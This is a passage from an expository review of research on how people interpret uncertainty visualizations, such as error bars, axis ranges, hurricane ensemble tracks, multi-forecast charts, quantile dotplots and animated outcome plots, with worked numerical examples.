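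About half of the error in what people offered to pay remained even after they had read the exact odds. They could see their earlier answers while revising them, which may have kept the new offers high. Some people may also have had trouble turning a 7-point advantage into a price. A third experiment combined the exact odds with each of the other sentences, and no combination worked better than the odds alone.

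### Do experts read the bars correctly?

Researchers and doctors can also significantly overestimate a treatment's effect when a chart shows only the precision of the estimates. *An illusion of predictability in scientific results* (Zhang, Heck and colleagues, 2023) reports three experiments in which medical professionals, data scientists and university faculty viewed charts of scientific findings. The charts showed only the precision of the estimates, only the variability of outcomes, or both. Showing both gave readers a more accurate picture and, on average, didn't seem to change their other impressions of the findings.

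Experts also have trouble using confidence intervals for their intended purpose of judging whether two means differ reliably. In *Researchers misunderstand confidence intervals and standard error bars*, Belia, Fidler and colleagues (2005) asked researchers who had published in psychology, behavioural neuroscience and medical journals to adjust a chart until two means with error bars were just significantly different (p < 0.05). The 473 responses suggested that many had severe misconceptions. They did not adequately distinguish confidence intervals from standard error bars, or appreciate that it matters whether the two means come from different people or from the same people measured twice.

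Two independent means can differ significantly even when their 95% confidence intervals overlap, contrary to a common belief. If the intervals don't overlap, the difference is significant. Cumming and Finch (2005), in *Inference by Eye*, explain this using the margin of error, which is the distance from the mean to one end of its interval. If both means have a margin of error w, the margin of error for the difference between them is √(w² + w²), or about 1.41w. The difference is significant once it exceeds 1.41w, but the intervals overlap until it exceeds 2w.

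The drug trial with 100 people per group falls in this range. Each margin of error is 2.94, so the difference has to exceed 4.16 to be significant and 5.88 for the intervals not to overlap. The observed difference is 5, which gives a p-value of about 0.018, although the intervals overlap between 102.1 and 102.9.

SE bars are only about half as long as 95% confidence intervals, so the same picture means something else.

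| Error bars | p-value when the bars just touch | Position of the bars when p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% confidence intervals | 0.006 | They overlap by about 30% of their length |
| One SE each side | 0.16 | There is a space of about 0.8 SE between them |

A small gap between SE bars doesn't establish a significant difference. These figures apply to large, independent groups with about the same precision. With SD bars, readers can't judge significance from overlap unless they also know the group sizes.

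None of these rules applies if a researcher tests the same people before and after a treatment. People who score high the first time tend to score high again, and this correlation makes the estimate of the average change much more precise than the intervals around the two means imply. Cumming and Finch give an example with a correlation of 0.85. If both sets of scores have the same SD and each mean has a margin of error w, the margin of error for the change is w√(2 × (1 − 0.85)), or about 0.55w. The two intervals could then overlap by 73% of their length when the change is just significant.

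Plotting the difference with its own confidence interval is safer. In the drug trial with 400 people per group, the difference would be 5 points, with an interval from 2.9 to 7.1. Readers could see at once that the interval excludes zero, whatever the design of the study. They would still need the spread of scores to work out that a treated person has only a 59% chance of outscoring an untreated one.

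### How the range of the axis changes the judged effect

In *Graph Construction*, Witt (2019) varied the vertical axis by itself in five experiments with college students. The graphs showed simulated memory test scores, either as bars for two study methods or as a line against hours spent studying. The SD was always 10 points, and the means differed by up to 8. Each student classified 480 graphs as showing no effect or a small, medium or big one. Witt scored the answers using a convention in psychology that divides the difference by the SD, so 3 points (0.3 SDs) counted as small, 5 as medium and 8 as big.

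Students saw the same data on three axes: the full range from 0 to 100, the smallest range that fitted the data, and a range of 1 to 2 standard deviations centred on the overall mean. On the full range, they judged 86% of the graphs to show no effect or a small one, when only half did. On the smallest range, they called 49% of the real effects big, when at most a third were. Their judgements were least biased on the range of 1 to 2 standard deviations, where they also distinguished best between effects of different sizes.

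Geometry explains much of this. An axis that just fits the data stretches every gap to about the height of the chart, so a difference of 1 point looks much like a difference of 8. On the full range, a difference of 8 points takes up only 8% of the height. On a range of 15 points, or 1.5 SDs, a small effect of 3 points takes up 20% of the height and a big effect of 8 points takes up 53%.

The students' classifications are weaker evidence of error than these percentages suggest. Only one of the five experiments included error bars, so nothing on most of the graphs indicated that 5 points should count as a medium effect, and calling it small on a 100-point test was reasonable. But students also classified the same data differently when only the axis changed, which is a mistake whichever label is right.

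Witt recommends extending the axis 0.75 SDs above and below the overall mean, for a total range of 1.5 SDs. The exact figure doesn't seem critical, since ranges from 1 to 2 SDs gave similar results. The axis sometimes has to be longer to fit the error bars or a very large effect. Setting the range in SDs makes the distance on the page proportional to the difference in SDs, so people who use the distance heuristic reach a sensible answer without having to think about spread. They will still be misled when they compare the chart with one that follows another rule.

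### An axis scaled to the SD or one that starts at zero

Designers often learn that the axis of a bar graph must start at zero, because the length of a bar represents its value. Witt's range would usually break that rule. The table shows how the results of the drug trial with 400 people per group would look on four different axes.

| Vertical axis | Share of the height taken up by the 5-point difference | Height of the treated group's bar relative to the other |
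|---|---|---|
| Just fits the confidence intervals (98.5 to 106.5) | 63% | 4.4 times |
| 1.5 SDs (91.25 to 113.75) | 22% | 1.57 times |
| Just fits the prediction intervals (71 to 134) | 8% | 1.17 times |
| Starts at zero (0 to 134) | 4% | 1.05 times |

Only the axis that starts at zero shows the correct ratio between the bars, with the treated group's bar 5% taller. But the difference is hard to see on that axis, and the ratio may not matter. Adding 1,000 points to every score would shrink the 5% difference to less than 0.5% without changing the drug's effect relative to the spread of scores. The axis that spans 1.5 SDs makes the difference visible but modest, which suits an effect of a third of an SD. If the chart uses bars, though, some readers may conclude that the treated group did 57% better.

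Witt acknowledges this problem and notes that the experiments can't settle it, because students rated the size of the effect and never compared the bars' lengths. The simplest solution is to plot points instead of bars. A point represents a value by its position and has no length to misread, so the axis doesn't need to include zero. Points also avoid the within-the-bar bias.

How much a shortened axis misleads readers of bar charts depends on what they are judging. Long and Kay (2024), in *To Cut or Not To Cut*, found that cutting off the lower part of the axis didn't affect how well people judged the difference between two bars. When people judged relative growth, some cuts made little difference, but others very probably made their judgements worse. A cut can even reverse which of two increases looks proportionally larger. Growth from 100 to 120 (20%) is faster than growth from 50 to 58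 (16%), but if the axis starts at 45, the visible bars grow by 36% and 160%. These results don't contradict Witt's, because a reader can correctly see that two bars differ by 5 points and still be influenced by the axis when deciding whether 5 points is a lot.

An axis of 1.5 SDs is also too short for 95% prediction intervals, which are almost 4 SDs long. A designer who wants to show both the gap and the full spread on one chart needs a wide axis, on which the gap in the drug trial takes up only 8% of the height. Alternatively, the designer can plot the means and their confidence intervals on the shorter axis and add a sentence saying that a treated person outscored an untreated one about 59 times in 100. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that the sentence would help, although they tested it with a much narrower axis.

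## How people read ensembles drawn as separate forecasts

Instead of choosing an interval, a designer can draw each forecast in the ensemble as its own line. Readers then have no band edge to mistake for a limit, and they can see whether the forecasts cluster. But single lines attract attention, and people tend to give too much weight to a line that happens to pass through the place they care about.

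### When a hurricane track crosses a town

Maps of possible hurricane tracks avoid some of the misreadings of the forecast cone. In the first experiment of *Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data*, 179 students saw either a cone or a set of tracks and judged the storm's size or wind speed at an oil rig. Afterwards, 70% of the cone group agreed that the map showed the hurricane getting larger over time, compared with 39% of the track group. Even 39% is high, perhaps because the tracks also spread apart.

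The gaps between tracks misled people about wind speed. Students had instructions to assume that the storm would hit the rig, so the rig's distance from the middle of the forecast shouldn't have affected their estimates of wind speed. But with the tracks, their estimates fell by about 0.4 steps on a nine-step scale for every 100 km from the middle, twice as fast as with the cone. Students seem to have taken widely spaced lines as a sign of a weaker storm.

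Two further experiments tested the influence of a single line. In one, 43 students saw two rigs about 100 km apart and chose which would suffer more damage. The rig nearer the middle was the better answer, because the tracks were denser there. When the nearer rig lay on a track, students chose the farther one in only 12 of 688 trials. When the farther rig lay on a track and the nearer one lay between tracks, they chose the farther one in 304 of 688 trials (44%). The other experiment let 35 students answer that the damage would be equal. Leaving out those answers, they chose the farther rig in 1 of 481 trials when the nearer one was on a track, and in 238 of 420 (57%) when the farther one was. (The study's statistical model gives lower estimates than these counts, 36% and 45%.)

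A town on a forecast track is in almost the same danger as one just beside it, because the tracks are only a sample of the paths the storm could take. Another sample would have put the tracks in slightly different places.

Padilla (2018), in *Visual-spatial biases in ensemble cognition*, tested whether more tracks would weaken the effect. Each of 200 students saw maps with 9, 17, 33 or 65 tracks and rated the damage to one rig from 1 (none) to 7 (severe). A track crossed the rig in half of the trials, and in the other half that track was at the mirror-image position on the other side of the forecast, so the overall spread was the same.

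| Tracks on the map | Rating with a track on the rig | Rating with no track on the rig | Difference | Chance of each track if all are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 4.55 | 2.84 | 1.71 | 11% |
| 17 | 4.27 | 2.99 | 1.28 | 5.9% |
| 33 | 3.98 | 2.80 | 1.18 | 3.0% |
| 65 | 4.24 | 2.68 | 1.56 | 1.5% |

Going from 9 tracks to 33 reduced the difference in ratings by 31%, although the chance of each track fell by 73%. Damage ratings aren't probabilities, so the two needn't fall at the same rate. But the difference grew again with 65 tracks, when each track should have mattered least. Padilla found that only 42% of people who saw 65 tracks correctly rejected the idea that the map showed every path the hurricane could take, compared with 63% of those who saw 9. In the 65-track group, people who got this wrong also reacted more strongly to a track on the rig (1.68 points against 1.38).

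Even with 9 tracks, a reader who took one track through the rig to mean an 11% chance of a direct hit would be far too pessimistic. Padilla drew the track directions from a normal distribution with an SD of 5 degrees and placed the rigs 12 or 14 degrees from the middle. A storm from this distribution has about a 0.9% chance of passing within 1 degree of a rig at 12 degrees, whether or not a track is drawn through the rig. An estimate of one in 9 is therefore about 12 times too high, and one in 33 is about 3 times too high.

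The students didn't know the SD, and could reasonably have taken an outlying track as slight evidence that the storm might go that way. That would justify some extra concern for the whole area around the track, but not much more concern for a rig the track hit than for one it narrowly missed. The maps may also have exaggerated the effect. Padilla left a gap in the tracks around each rig so that only one track could cross the rig, which probably made that track stand out.

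### Why training only partly helps

Some people deliberately give extra weight to a track on the rig. Padilla asked 20 students to think aloud while they judged maps with 9 tracks. The students mentioned distance from the middle of the forecast in about 69% of trials, and a track on the rig in about 35%. Seventeen of the 20 wanted more information about how to read the maps, including whether a track on the rig mattered.

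In a third experiment, Padilla gave 80 students that information. Half watched a short video about how forecasters produce the tracks and why the lines are only a subset of the possible paths. The other half watched a longer version that also warned them about the effect of a track crossing the rig and had them practice resisting it. Padilla compared both groups with the students who had seen 9 tracks in the first experiment.

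| Video | Extra damage when a track crossed the rig | Correctly denied that places on a track are more likely to be hit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.70 points | 35% |
| How forecasters produce the tracks | 0.96 points | 42% |
| The same, with a warning and practice | 0.66 points | 90% |

The longer video persuaded almost everyone that a track on the rig didn't matter, but more than a third of the effect remained. The 10% who still held the mistaken belief can't have produced all of what remained, because their ratings would have had to differ by an average of 6.6 points, and the largest possible difference on the scale is 6. Some students must have known the right answer and still rated the damage higher when a track crossed the rig.

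The bar-tip limit error seemed to depend largely on what people believed about bars. Mistaken beliefs explain part of the effect with hurricane tracks, and attention may explain some of the rest. Padilla suggests that a line through the point of interest attracts attention and so gets more weight in the judgement, but the experiments didn't measure where people looked.

### What people see in a band and in the lines behind it

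Forecasts over time also raise the question of whether readers can tell how the possible outcomes are distributed. In *Seeing Through the Forecast Clutter*, Zou, Wu and colleagues (2026) used real temperature projections from 22 climate models and made three artificial sets of forecasts: one evenly spread, one normally distributed and one split into two clusters.

They recruited 480 US residents for the first experiment and analysed answers from 440. Each person saw one of the four sets in one of four designs: all 22 forecasts as lines, a selection of nine lines, a 95% band, or a 95% band with a darker 50% band inside it. Both band designs also showed the median as a line. People then chose which of several small charts had the same shape as the forecasts they had seen, or answered that none did.

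People identified the shape most accurately from the 22 lines. When the forecasts were evenly spread, the chance of a correct answer was 64 percentage points higher with the lines than with the double band (95% interval 43 to 81 points). People wrongly chose the normal distribution more often with the bands, especially the double band.

When the normal distribution was the right answer, people who saw bands also chose it less often than people who saw lines. The bands therefore don't seem to have given people a firm impression of a bell curve. More likely, people couldn't tell the shapes apart and often guessed that the forecasts were normal, which would fit the mixed evidence on what people picture inside an interval.

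A 95% band alone doesn't contain enough information to identify the shape, but a double band can. In a normal distribution, the 50% band is about 34% as wide as the 95% band. It is about 53% as wide if the forecasts are evenly spread, and about 50% for the two clusters that Zou and colleagues used for high emissions in 2099. If they calculated the bands from percentiles, a skilled reader could have ruled out a normal distribution in the last two cases. (If they calculated them from the SD, the ratio would always have been 34%, and the chart itself would have suggested a normal distribution.)

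The mistake matters most for values near the median. In that two-cluster set, the clusters were centred 2.5 degrees above and below the median, each with an SD of 1.5 degrees. The chance of a temperature within 1 degree of the median is about 15%. A reader who pictures a normal distribution with the same 95% band would put it at 31%.

The advantage of the lines may be smaller than these results suggest. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that the answer options were small line charts, so people who had seen lines could have matched the pictures without thinking about the distribution. A second question, about the year 2099 alone, used rows of marks as answer options instead. Its results mostly favored lines too but were weaker, and with two clusters, nine lines were no better than bands. Matching may therefore explain some of the advantage in the first question.

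### The highest line as a limit

Zou and colleagues also asked which of two dots marked a realistic upper limit for the temperature. One dot was at or just above the highest forecast, and the other was slightly below it. People who saw lines were much more likely than people who saw bands to choose the higher dot, whichever set of forecasts they had.

People may still have used the extent heuristic with lines. A 95% band can end below the highest forecast, so they may have taken the furthest visible edge as the limit in both designs. The real temperature can also exceed the highest line. If it were equally likely to rank anywhere among the 22 forecasts, it would have a 1 in 23 chance (4.3%) of exceeding them all, and the chance could be higher if the models share an error.

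The second experiment tested whether the look of the outer lines affected the judged limit. Zou and colleagues recruited another 900 people, analysed the answers of 796, and used the nine-line group from the first experiment for comparison. They made a line fainter or thinner if few other forecasts were near it. When the faintest lines had 26% opacity, people were less likely to choose the higher dot. When the forecasts formed two clusters, the chance of choosing it fell by 23 percentage points (95% interval 4 to 43). Thinner lines had no reliable effect.

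Only 2% of people said they couldn't see the faintest two lines, while 24% chose the lower dot, so most of those who chose it had apparently discounted lines they could see. But with 10% opacity the fall was only 14 points, and its interval included zero. Fainter lines should have had at least as strong an effect, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Fading could help readers if it represented how reliable each forecast was. In this experiment, a line was faint only because it was isolated, which readers could already see from its position. A reader who trusted a forecast less because it was isolated, and less again because it was faint, would be counting its isolation twice.

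### Choosing which forecasts to draw

A chart with dozens of lines is hard to read, so designers often draw only some of them. Which ones they draw affects what readers can infer from the number of lines in an area. For the nine-line charts, Zou and colleagues chose forecasts at equally spaced percentiles, including the lowest and the highest. If 65% of the original forecasts were close together, about six of the nine lines would be too.

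Another method, horizon sampling, gives unusual forecasts a larger share of the lines. *Designing and Evaluating Sampling Strategies for Multiple-Forecast Visualization (MFV)* (Zou, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes the method, which sorts forecasts into eight groups by their values on the final date. The designer then plots one forecast chosen at random from each group. Suppose 13 of 20 forecasts are close enough to share a group and the other seven are far apart. The 13 make up 65% of the forecasts but get one of the eight lines, so a reader who treats the lines as equally likely will give them a combined weight of 12.5%.

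The researchers designed horizon sampling to favour outliers, to direct attention to the full range of forecasts. *Striking a Balance* (Zou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared it with other ways of combining forecasts, from drawing every line to drawing only a summary. The two experiments had 695 and 389 participants and used 14 measures of judgement. People predicted future trends better with horizon sampling and were less surprised by the actual outcomes, but no design was best on every measure.

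People can make better predictions without understanding the probabilities any better. A design that emphasises outliers will do well if some of the actual outcomes are unusual, and the 2024 version of the research used only five sets of COVID-19 forecasts. With so few outcomes, chance could strongly affect which design looks best. A designer who wants readers to judge probabilities should select forecasts that preserve the proportions in the full ensemble, or state how many forecasts each line represents.

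### Averaging forecasts or picking one

Some charts show only a few forecasts, each with its own uncertainty. *Examining Interpretation Strategies for Multiple Forecast Visualizations with Two and Four Forecasts* (Padilla, Fygenson and colleagues, 2026) reports one experiment with two forecasts and another with four, each with 500 participants. The experiments used five types of display: medians alone, 95% confidence intervals, SD intervals, density plots and hypothetical outcome plots. The forecasts agreed closely in some charts and were far apart in others.

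The researchers asked people to predict hypothetical events and examined 18 strategies. Many participants tried to average the forecasts by eye. Others picked one forecast as the most likely outcome and ignored the rest. Some relied on accidental features of the drawing, such as the point where two curves crossed or the caps at the ends of an interval.

How much the strategy matters depends on how far apart the forecasts are. Suppose two equally credible forecasts each have a standard deviation of 5, and a reader wants to know the chance of a value above 55.

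| How the reader uses the forecasts | Forecasts centred on 48 and 52 | Forecasts centred on 40 and 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Gives both equal weight | 18% | 42% |
| Imagines a single forecast halfway between | 16% | 16% |
| Picks the higher forecast | 27% | 84% |
| Picks the lower forecast | 8% | 0.1% |

When the forecasts are far apart, averaging their positions gives a poor estimate of the probabilities. Someone who imagines a single forecast centred on 50 would expect a value between 45 and 55 about 68% of the time. If either forecast could be right, the chance of a value in that range is only 16%.

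Padilla and colleagues describe picking one forecast as a departure from what a rational agent would do. This is fair if the reader wants a probability or the estimate with the smallest average squared error, which is 50 in this example. But a value near 60 is almost four times as likely as one near 50, so a reader who has to name the most likely value, and gets no credit for being moderately close, should pick 40 or 60.

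Answers alone may not show which strategy a person used. Two density curves with the same SD cross halfway between their centres, at 50 in this example. The 95% intervals also nearly meet there, with one ending at 49.8 and the other beginning at 50.2. A person who answers 50 could have averaged the forecasts, chosen the crossing point or looked at the caps. Using charts with unequal SDs or asking people to explain their answers would help to distinguish these strategies.

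### When it is reasonable to weight the worst forecast

Readers who give extra weight to the most alarming forecast may be misreading the chart or being cautious because they don't know which forecast to trust. Sarma, Hedayati and Kay (2025), in *More Forecasts, More (Decision) Problems*, studied this with an imaginary aid budget for alpacas in Peru. Sending blankets cost $1,000 a night, while failing to send them on a freezing night cost $5,000. With a single forecast, sending blankets costs less on average once the chance of freezing exceeds 1,000 / 5,000 = 20%.

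People first made 18 decisions from single forecasts, then 12 from several forecasts, all from reliable agencies. Each forecast was a curve showing the probability that the temperature would be below any given value. In the first experiment, 80 people saw seven separate curves, and 76 saw a probability box, which shades the area between the outermost curves and leaves out the curves in between.

Both groups relied mainly on the worst case. Sarma and colleagues modelled each decision as a weighted average of the best and worst forecasts, and the average weight on the worst forecast was 74% with separate curves and 77% with the box. The next table shows the results of applying several rules to one plausible set of seven forecasts, in which the chances of freezing are 30, 24, 17, 10, 7, 6 and 3%.

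| Rule | Chance of freezing used | Decision with a 20% cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Best forecast only | 3% | Don't send |
| Equal weight to all seven | 14% | Don't send |
| 75% weight on the worst, 25% on the best | 23% | Send |
| Worst forecast only | 30% | Send |

No rule in the table is simply correct. If the forecasts are equally likely to be right, a person who wants the lowest average cost should use 14% and keep the money. But a person can have no reason to prefer one forecast without knowing that they are equally likely. The average also depends on how many agencies publish, so if three more copied the forecast of 3%, it would fall to about 11% without any new evidence. Some decision theorists therefore recommend the action with the best result under its worst forecast. Sending blankets always costs $1,000, while not sending them costs an average of $1,500 under the worst forecast,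 so a person following this rule would send them.

The cautious rule also has a weakness, because a single bad forecast can determine the decision. Participants didn't follow it strictly, which would have meant ignoring where most of the forecasts lay. In the second experiment, with 142 people, 19 forecasts were close together and one stood apart. The average weight on the worst forecast was 86% when the 19 were at the cold end, but only 36% when they were at the warm end and the outlier was cold.

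Discounting the cold outlier is also defensible, since the other 19 agencies disagreed with it. Someone who dropped it and averaged the others would have given the worst forecast a weight of about 15%. Participants actually gave it 36% on average, but they differed considerably. Sarma and colleagues estimate that 39% of participants gave the worst forecast less than a fifth of the weight, while 31% gave it more than half.

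People were less cautious about the cost of a mistake. With single forecasts, the average participant sent blankets half the time when the chance of freezing was 31%, well above the best cut-off of 20%. In the example above, putting 75% of the weight on the worst forecast gives a 23% chance of freezing, so even this person would usually not send blankets. One participant described a cut-off of about 40% as "the most conservative and safe choice". Setting the cut-off too high is an error however a person combines forecasts, because people did it even with a single forecast, when there was nothing to combine.

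Caution can't justify the reaction to hurricane tracks either. A cautious resident has good reason to prepare when the storm could plausibly reach the town, and that reason is nearly as strong when the closest track passes just outside the town as when it crosses it. The tracks on Padilla's maps were also samples from one distribution, so their density indicated the probability of a hit, whereas the alpaca forecasts came from separate agencies and the chart didn't show how likely each was to be right.

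## Whether counting dots or watching random draws improves probability judgements

The hurricane tracks on Padilla's maps were random samples, but a forecaster who can calculate the whole distribution can choose where to place the marks. A quantile dotplot places dots at equal intervals of probability so that readers can count them. A hypothetical outcome plot still uses random draws but shows each one only briefly.

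### Building a quantile dotplot

To make a plot with 20 dots, a designer divides the distribution into 20 slices that each hold 5% of the probability, and puts a dot at the middle of each slice. The first dot goes at the value that 2.5% of outcomes fall below, the next at the value that 7.5% fall below, and so on up to 97.5%. The designer stacks dots that would overlap, so the columns are tallest where outcomes are most likely.

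In the earlier bus example, 18 of the 20 dots are at 8 minutes or later, so there is a 90% chance that the bus will take at least 8 minutes to arrive. A rider can also start from an acceptable risk of missing the bus. In *Quantile Dot Plot Example*, a demonstration from the charting tool Vega, a rider who is willing to miss 2 buses in 20 counts two dots from the left to find when to be at the stop. Before an important meeting, the same rider might accept a risk of only 1 in 20 and count one dot.

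Counting dots gives a slightly rounded answer. The second dot is at the 7.5% point and the third at the 12.5% point, so if 8 minutes falls between them, the exact chance is between 87.5% and 92.5%. Stacking the dots in columns can shift them slightly and add to this error.

*When (ish) is My Bus?* (Kay, Kola and colleagues, 2016) introduced the design and warned that random draws would be noisier. An estimate of a probability p from n random draws has a standard error of √(p(1 − p) / n). For the bus, this is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 20) ≈ 6.7 percentage points. The table shows how often 20 random dots would give each answer when the true chance is 90%.

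| Random dots at 8 minutes or later | Chance a reader would infer | How often this would happen |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 12% |
| 19 | 95% | 27% |
| 18 | 90% | 29% |
| 17 | 85% | 19% |
| 16 or fewer | 80% or less | 13% |

About one chart in eight would show no early buses, and a rider who counted correctly would conclude that there was no risk.

### Estimates and decisions at the bus stop

Dots may help readers estimate probabilities because people are bad at judging areas. With a density plot, a reader has to estimate what share of the area under the curve lies beyond some point. The blog post *Subtleties of discretized density plots* argues that dots replace this with a simpler judgement.

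Kay and colleagues tested the idea on 541 people, 90% of whom already used the transit app OneBusAway. Each person saw four displays in different scenarios, such as deciding whether there was time to buy a coffee. The displays were a density plot, a plot with 20 dots, a plot with 100 dots, and a stripeplot, which marks 50 quantiles with thin lines. Participants used a slider to estimate the chance that the bus would come within a given time.

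| Display | SD of the estimates when the true chance is 50% |
|---|---|
| 20 dots | 11 points |
| 100 dots | 13 points |
| Density plot | 13 points |
| Stripeplot | 16 points |

The standard deviation of people's estimates was about 1.15 times as large with the density plot as with 20 dots (95% interval 1.04 to 1.26). The paper's abstract incorrectly calls this a difference in variance. The gain from using dots is modest. If the estimates were normally distributed around 50%, two-thirds would lie between 39% and 61% with the dots and between 37% and 63% with the density plot.

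The dots didn't reduce bias, since estimates were slightly too high on average with every display. Kay and colleagues consider scatter the more important problem because regular users can learn to allow for a constant bias. That is reasonable for someone who catches the same bus every day, but a patient who sees one chart about one operation has no chance to learn. People also rated the dots less attractive than the curve (43 against 66 out of 100).

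The chart that gives people the most accurate estimates may not lead to the best decisions, so Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, paid people based on the results of their decisions. The analysis covered 408 US workers. Each used one of ten displays to decide when to be at a bus stop, and made up to 40 of these decisions. In one scenario, they earned 14 coins for each minute at a festival or at home afterwards, and lost 14 for each minute at the stop. They saw a simulated result after each decision, and their coins were converted into a bonus of about $1 to $2.40.

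Suppose a bus's arrival time is normally distributed with a mean of 10 minutes from now and an SD of 3 minutes, and anyone who misses it waits 30 minutes for the next one. Each extra minute at the festival gains the rider 28 coins, because it replaces a minute of waiting at the stop. Missing the bus costs about 30 × 28 = 840 coins. Staying another minute is worthwhile if the chance that the bus comes in that minute is below 28 / 840, or 3.3%. That chance is 2.5% in the fifth minute and 4.3% in the sixth, so the rider should be at the stop after 5 minutes and accept a 5% risk of missing the bus. On a plot with 20 dots, one dot lies to the left of that time.

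Fernandes and colleagues scored each choice by its expected payoff, as a share of the best possible. By the last trial, people shown 50 dots averaged 97% (95% interval 95 to 98), about 5 points more than people shown only a single predicted time. Their choices were also more consistent, with an SD of 3 points, 4 points lower than in the single-time group. People shown 20 dots did nearly as well.

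A sentence giving one probability was less dependable. On average, it worked about as well as 20 dots when it gave the time for which there was a 99% chance that the bus would arrive no earlier. People who saw the 85% time did little better than people with no information about uncertainty. In the example above, the 99% time is 3 minutes and the 85% time is about 7, so neither indicates that a rider should be there after 5 minutes.

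Counting may not explain why the dots helped. One of the other displays, which had nothing to count, was a curve showing the chance that the bus was still to come at each moment. It performed almost as well as 50 dots. Both displays make it easy to read the probability of catching the bus at any chosen time, whereas a density plot requires the reader to compare areas.

### Did the advantage of dots hold up in 2026?

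*Croissant Charts* (Fygenson, Bertini and Padilla, 2026) compared dotplots with density plots and a new design, the croissant chart. This is a density curve cut into vertical slices of equal probability, with a dot in each slice. It is meant to encourage counting while still looking continuous. Each of the 808 participants used one type of chart to compare pairs of normal distributions representing two chemicals in seawater. They said which chemical, if either, was more likely to be at or below a marked level. The right answer was always the chemical with the smaller SD.

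Half of the participants saw both distributions drawn at the same height, which saves space but means that equal areas no longer represent equal probabilities. On these charts, the odds of a correct answer were between 4 and 10 times as high with 20 dots as with density plots when the SDs were 2 and 5, 3 and 5, or 4 and 5. When the distributions had equal areas, as most software draws them, the results imply that the odds were only about 1.4 to 3 times as high with dots. Changing the height had little effect on how accurately people read the dotplots, because it doesn't change the number of dots, and 68% of the people who saw them reported counting.

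But when the SDs were 4.5 and 5, dotplots did worse than every other chart, perhaps because 20 dots can't reliably show such a small difference in probability. If the marked level is 5 units above the mean, for example, the chance of being at or below it is 86.7% for the narrower distribution and 84.1% for the wider one. Both plots then have three dots above the level, so someone who counts correctly will answer that the chances are equal. With 50 dots, the counts would be seven and eight. For many decisions, though, a difference of 2.6 percentage points wouldn't matter.

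Croissant charts with 20 slices beat density plots of equal height on all four pairs, roughly doubling the odds of a correct answer, but did worse than dotplots on the three easier pairs. Only 33% of people reported counting the slices.

### Other ways to misread the dots

Readers may stop counting when there are too many dots. Kay and colleagues infer this because 100 dots produced about as much scatter as a density plot, but they didn't observe how people read the charts. People can recognise groups of up to about four or five items at a glance, and the columns in a 20-dot plot are rarely taller than that. The best number of dots probably depends on the task. A rider who wants a small risk of missing the bus needs to count only the first few dots, which may be why 50 dots worked well for Fernandes and colleagues. *Recommendations for visual predictive checks in Bayesian workflow* (2025)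 also favours dotplots, partly because they allow quick estimates in the tails, but this advice comes from practical experience, not an experiment.

A gap between dots can also look like a range of impossible values. For the pupils' scores, with a mean of 50 and an SD of 10, the last two of 20 dots are at about 64 and 70, and 5% of pupils score in the gap between them. In a pilot study for the croissant charts, 301 people used dotplots, and some were confused when no dot lined up with the value in the question. Their comments show that some readers take the dots for separate values, but not how common this is or how much it changes their estimates.

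Readers may also give too much weight to the most extreme dot. In a 20-dot plot, the first and last dots are at the 2.5% and 97.5% points, where a 95% interval ends, so treating the last dot as a limit is the same mistake as treating the end of an error bar as one. A dot close to the value of interest might also have too much influence, as a hurricane track did when it crossed an oil rig. Moving the deadline from just before a dot to just after it changes the probability read from the dots by 5 percentage points, but hardly changes the true probability. Both possibilities are inferences from other charts, because the bus and croissant experiments didn't test for them.

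### Judging which quantity is larger from an animation

When two estimates are shown as dots with error bars, readers can measure the fixed gap between the dots and take the ends of the bars as limits. In a hypothetical outcome plot, both marks move in every frame, so there are no fixed gaps or limits, and readers can count how often one mark is higher than the other.

In the seawater experiment, Hullman and colleagues assigned 96 people to each of three displays: animations, error bars and violin plots. The table gives the average size of their errors, in percentage points, in estimating how often chemical B exceeded chemical A. The last column shows the error someone would make by ignoring the chart and always answering 50%.

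| Correct answer | Animation | Violin plot | Error bars | Always answering 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59% | 11 | 37 | 38 | 9 |
| 76% | 13 | 35 | 42 | 26 |
| 96% | 9 | 45 | 54 | 46 |
| 85% (correlated chemicals) | 10 | 63 | 60 | 35 |

The animation was far better on every chart, including the last, where it was the only display that showed the correlation. When people estimated how often B was the highest of three chemicals, their average error was 14 points with the animation and about 37 with the other displays.

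But people who saw error bars would have done better by ignoring them and answering 50% every time. Much of the animation's advantage therefore comes from how badly people did with the static charts, and it may not carry over to tasks where they understand the question better. The advantage had disappeared in Hofman and colleagues' boulder game. In the fantasy sports experiment, people's estimates were about as inaccurate with the animation as with intervals, and were best with dotplots.

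For a single chemical, the animation had no general advantage. When measurements varied widely (an SD of 17), people's estimates of the mean were off by 9.6 units with the animation but only 2.1 with error bars, which mark the mean with a line. But when the SD was 3, people estimated the chance of exceeding a threshold 5 units from the mean more accurately with the animation than with a violin plot.

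### Judging a trend from an animation

In *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Help Untrained Observers Judge Trends in Ambiguous Data* (2019), Kale, Nguyen and colleagues used a task closer to reading the news. Participants saw a year of monthly job figures and decided whether the job market was growing or flat. Two reference charts beside the figures showed how much each trend could vary by chance. The flat trend averaged 150,000 new jobs a month, the growing one rose from 150,000 to 350,000 over the year, and both had a standard deviation of 95,000.

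The researchers scored the evidence in each set of figures by calculating how many times more probable the figures were under one trend than under the other, then taking the base-10 logarithm of that ratio. A score of 1 means the figures were ten times more probable, and a score of 2 means a hundred times. The researchers then estimated how much evidence each person needed to be right about 75% of the time.

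In the first experiment, 50 people used both error bars and animated bars. They needed 0.68 units less evidence with the animation (95% interval 0.14 to 1.19), or a ratio about five times smaller. The animation also replaced a summary with separate outcomes, so the improvement may not be due to movement.

Kale and colleagues' second experiment compared animated lines with a static chart of 50 lines. People needed 1.22 units less evidence with the animation when each line appeared for 400 milliseconds (interval 0.26 to 2.18). At 100 milliseconds the difference was 0.74 units and could have been due to chance. Most people needed about the same amount of evidence whichever chart they saw. The average differed mainly because a few people, most of them in the static group, could barely distinguish the trends. The results suggest that animation helps some readers who can't make sense of many overlapping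 lines, but does little for the rest.

### What animation costs

An animation takes time to watch, and its viewers see only a sample of the possible outcomes. To reduce the standard error for the bus to 2.5 percentage points, a rider would have to watch 144 frames, which takes almost a minute at 400 milliseconds each. Halving that error would take four times as long. A 20-dot plot offers a precision of about 2.5 percentage points at once.

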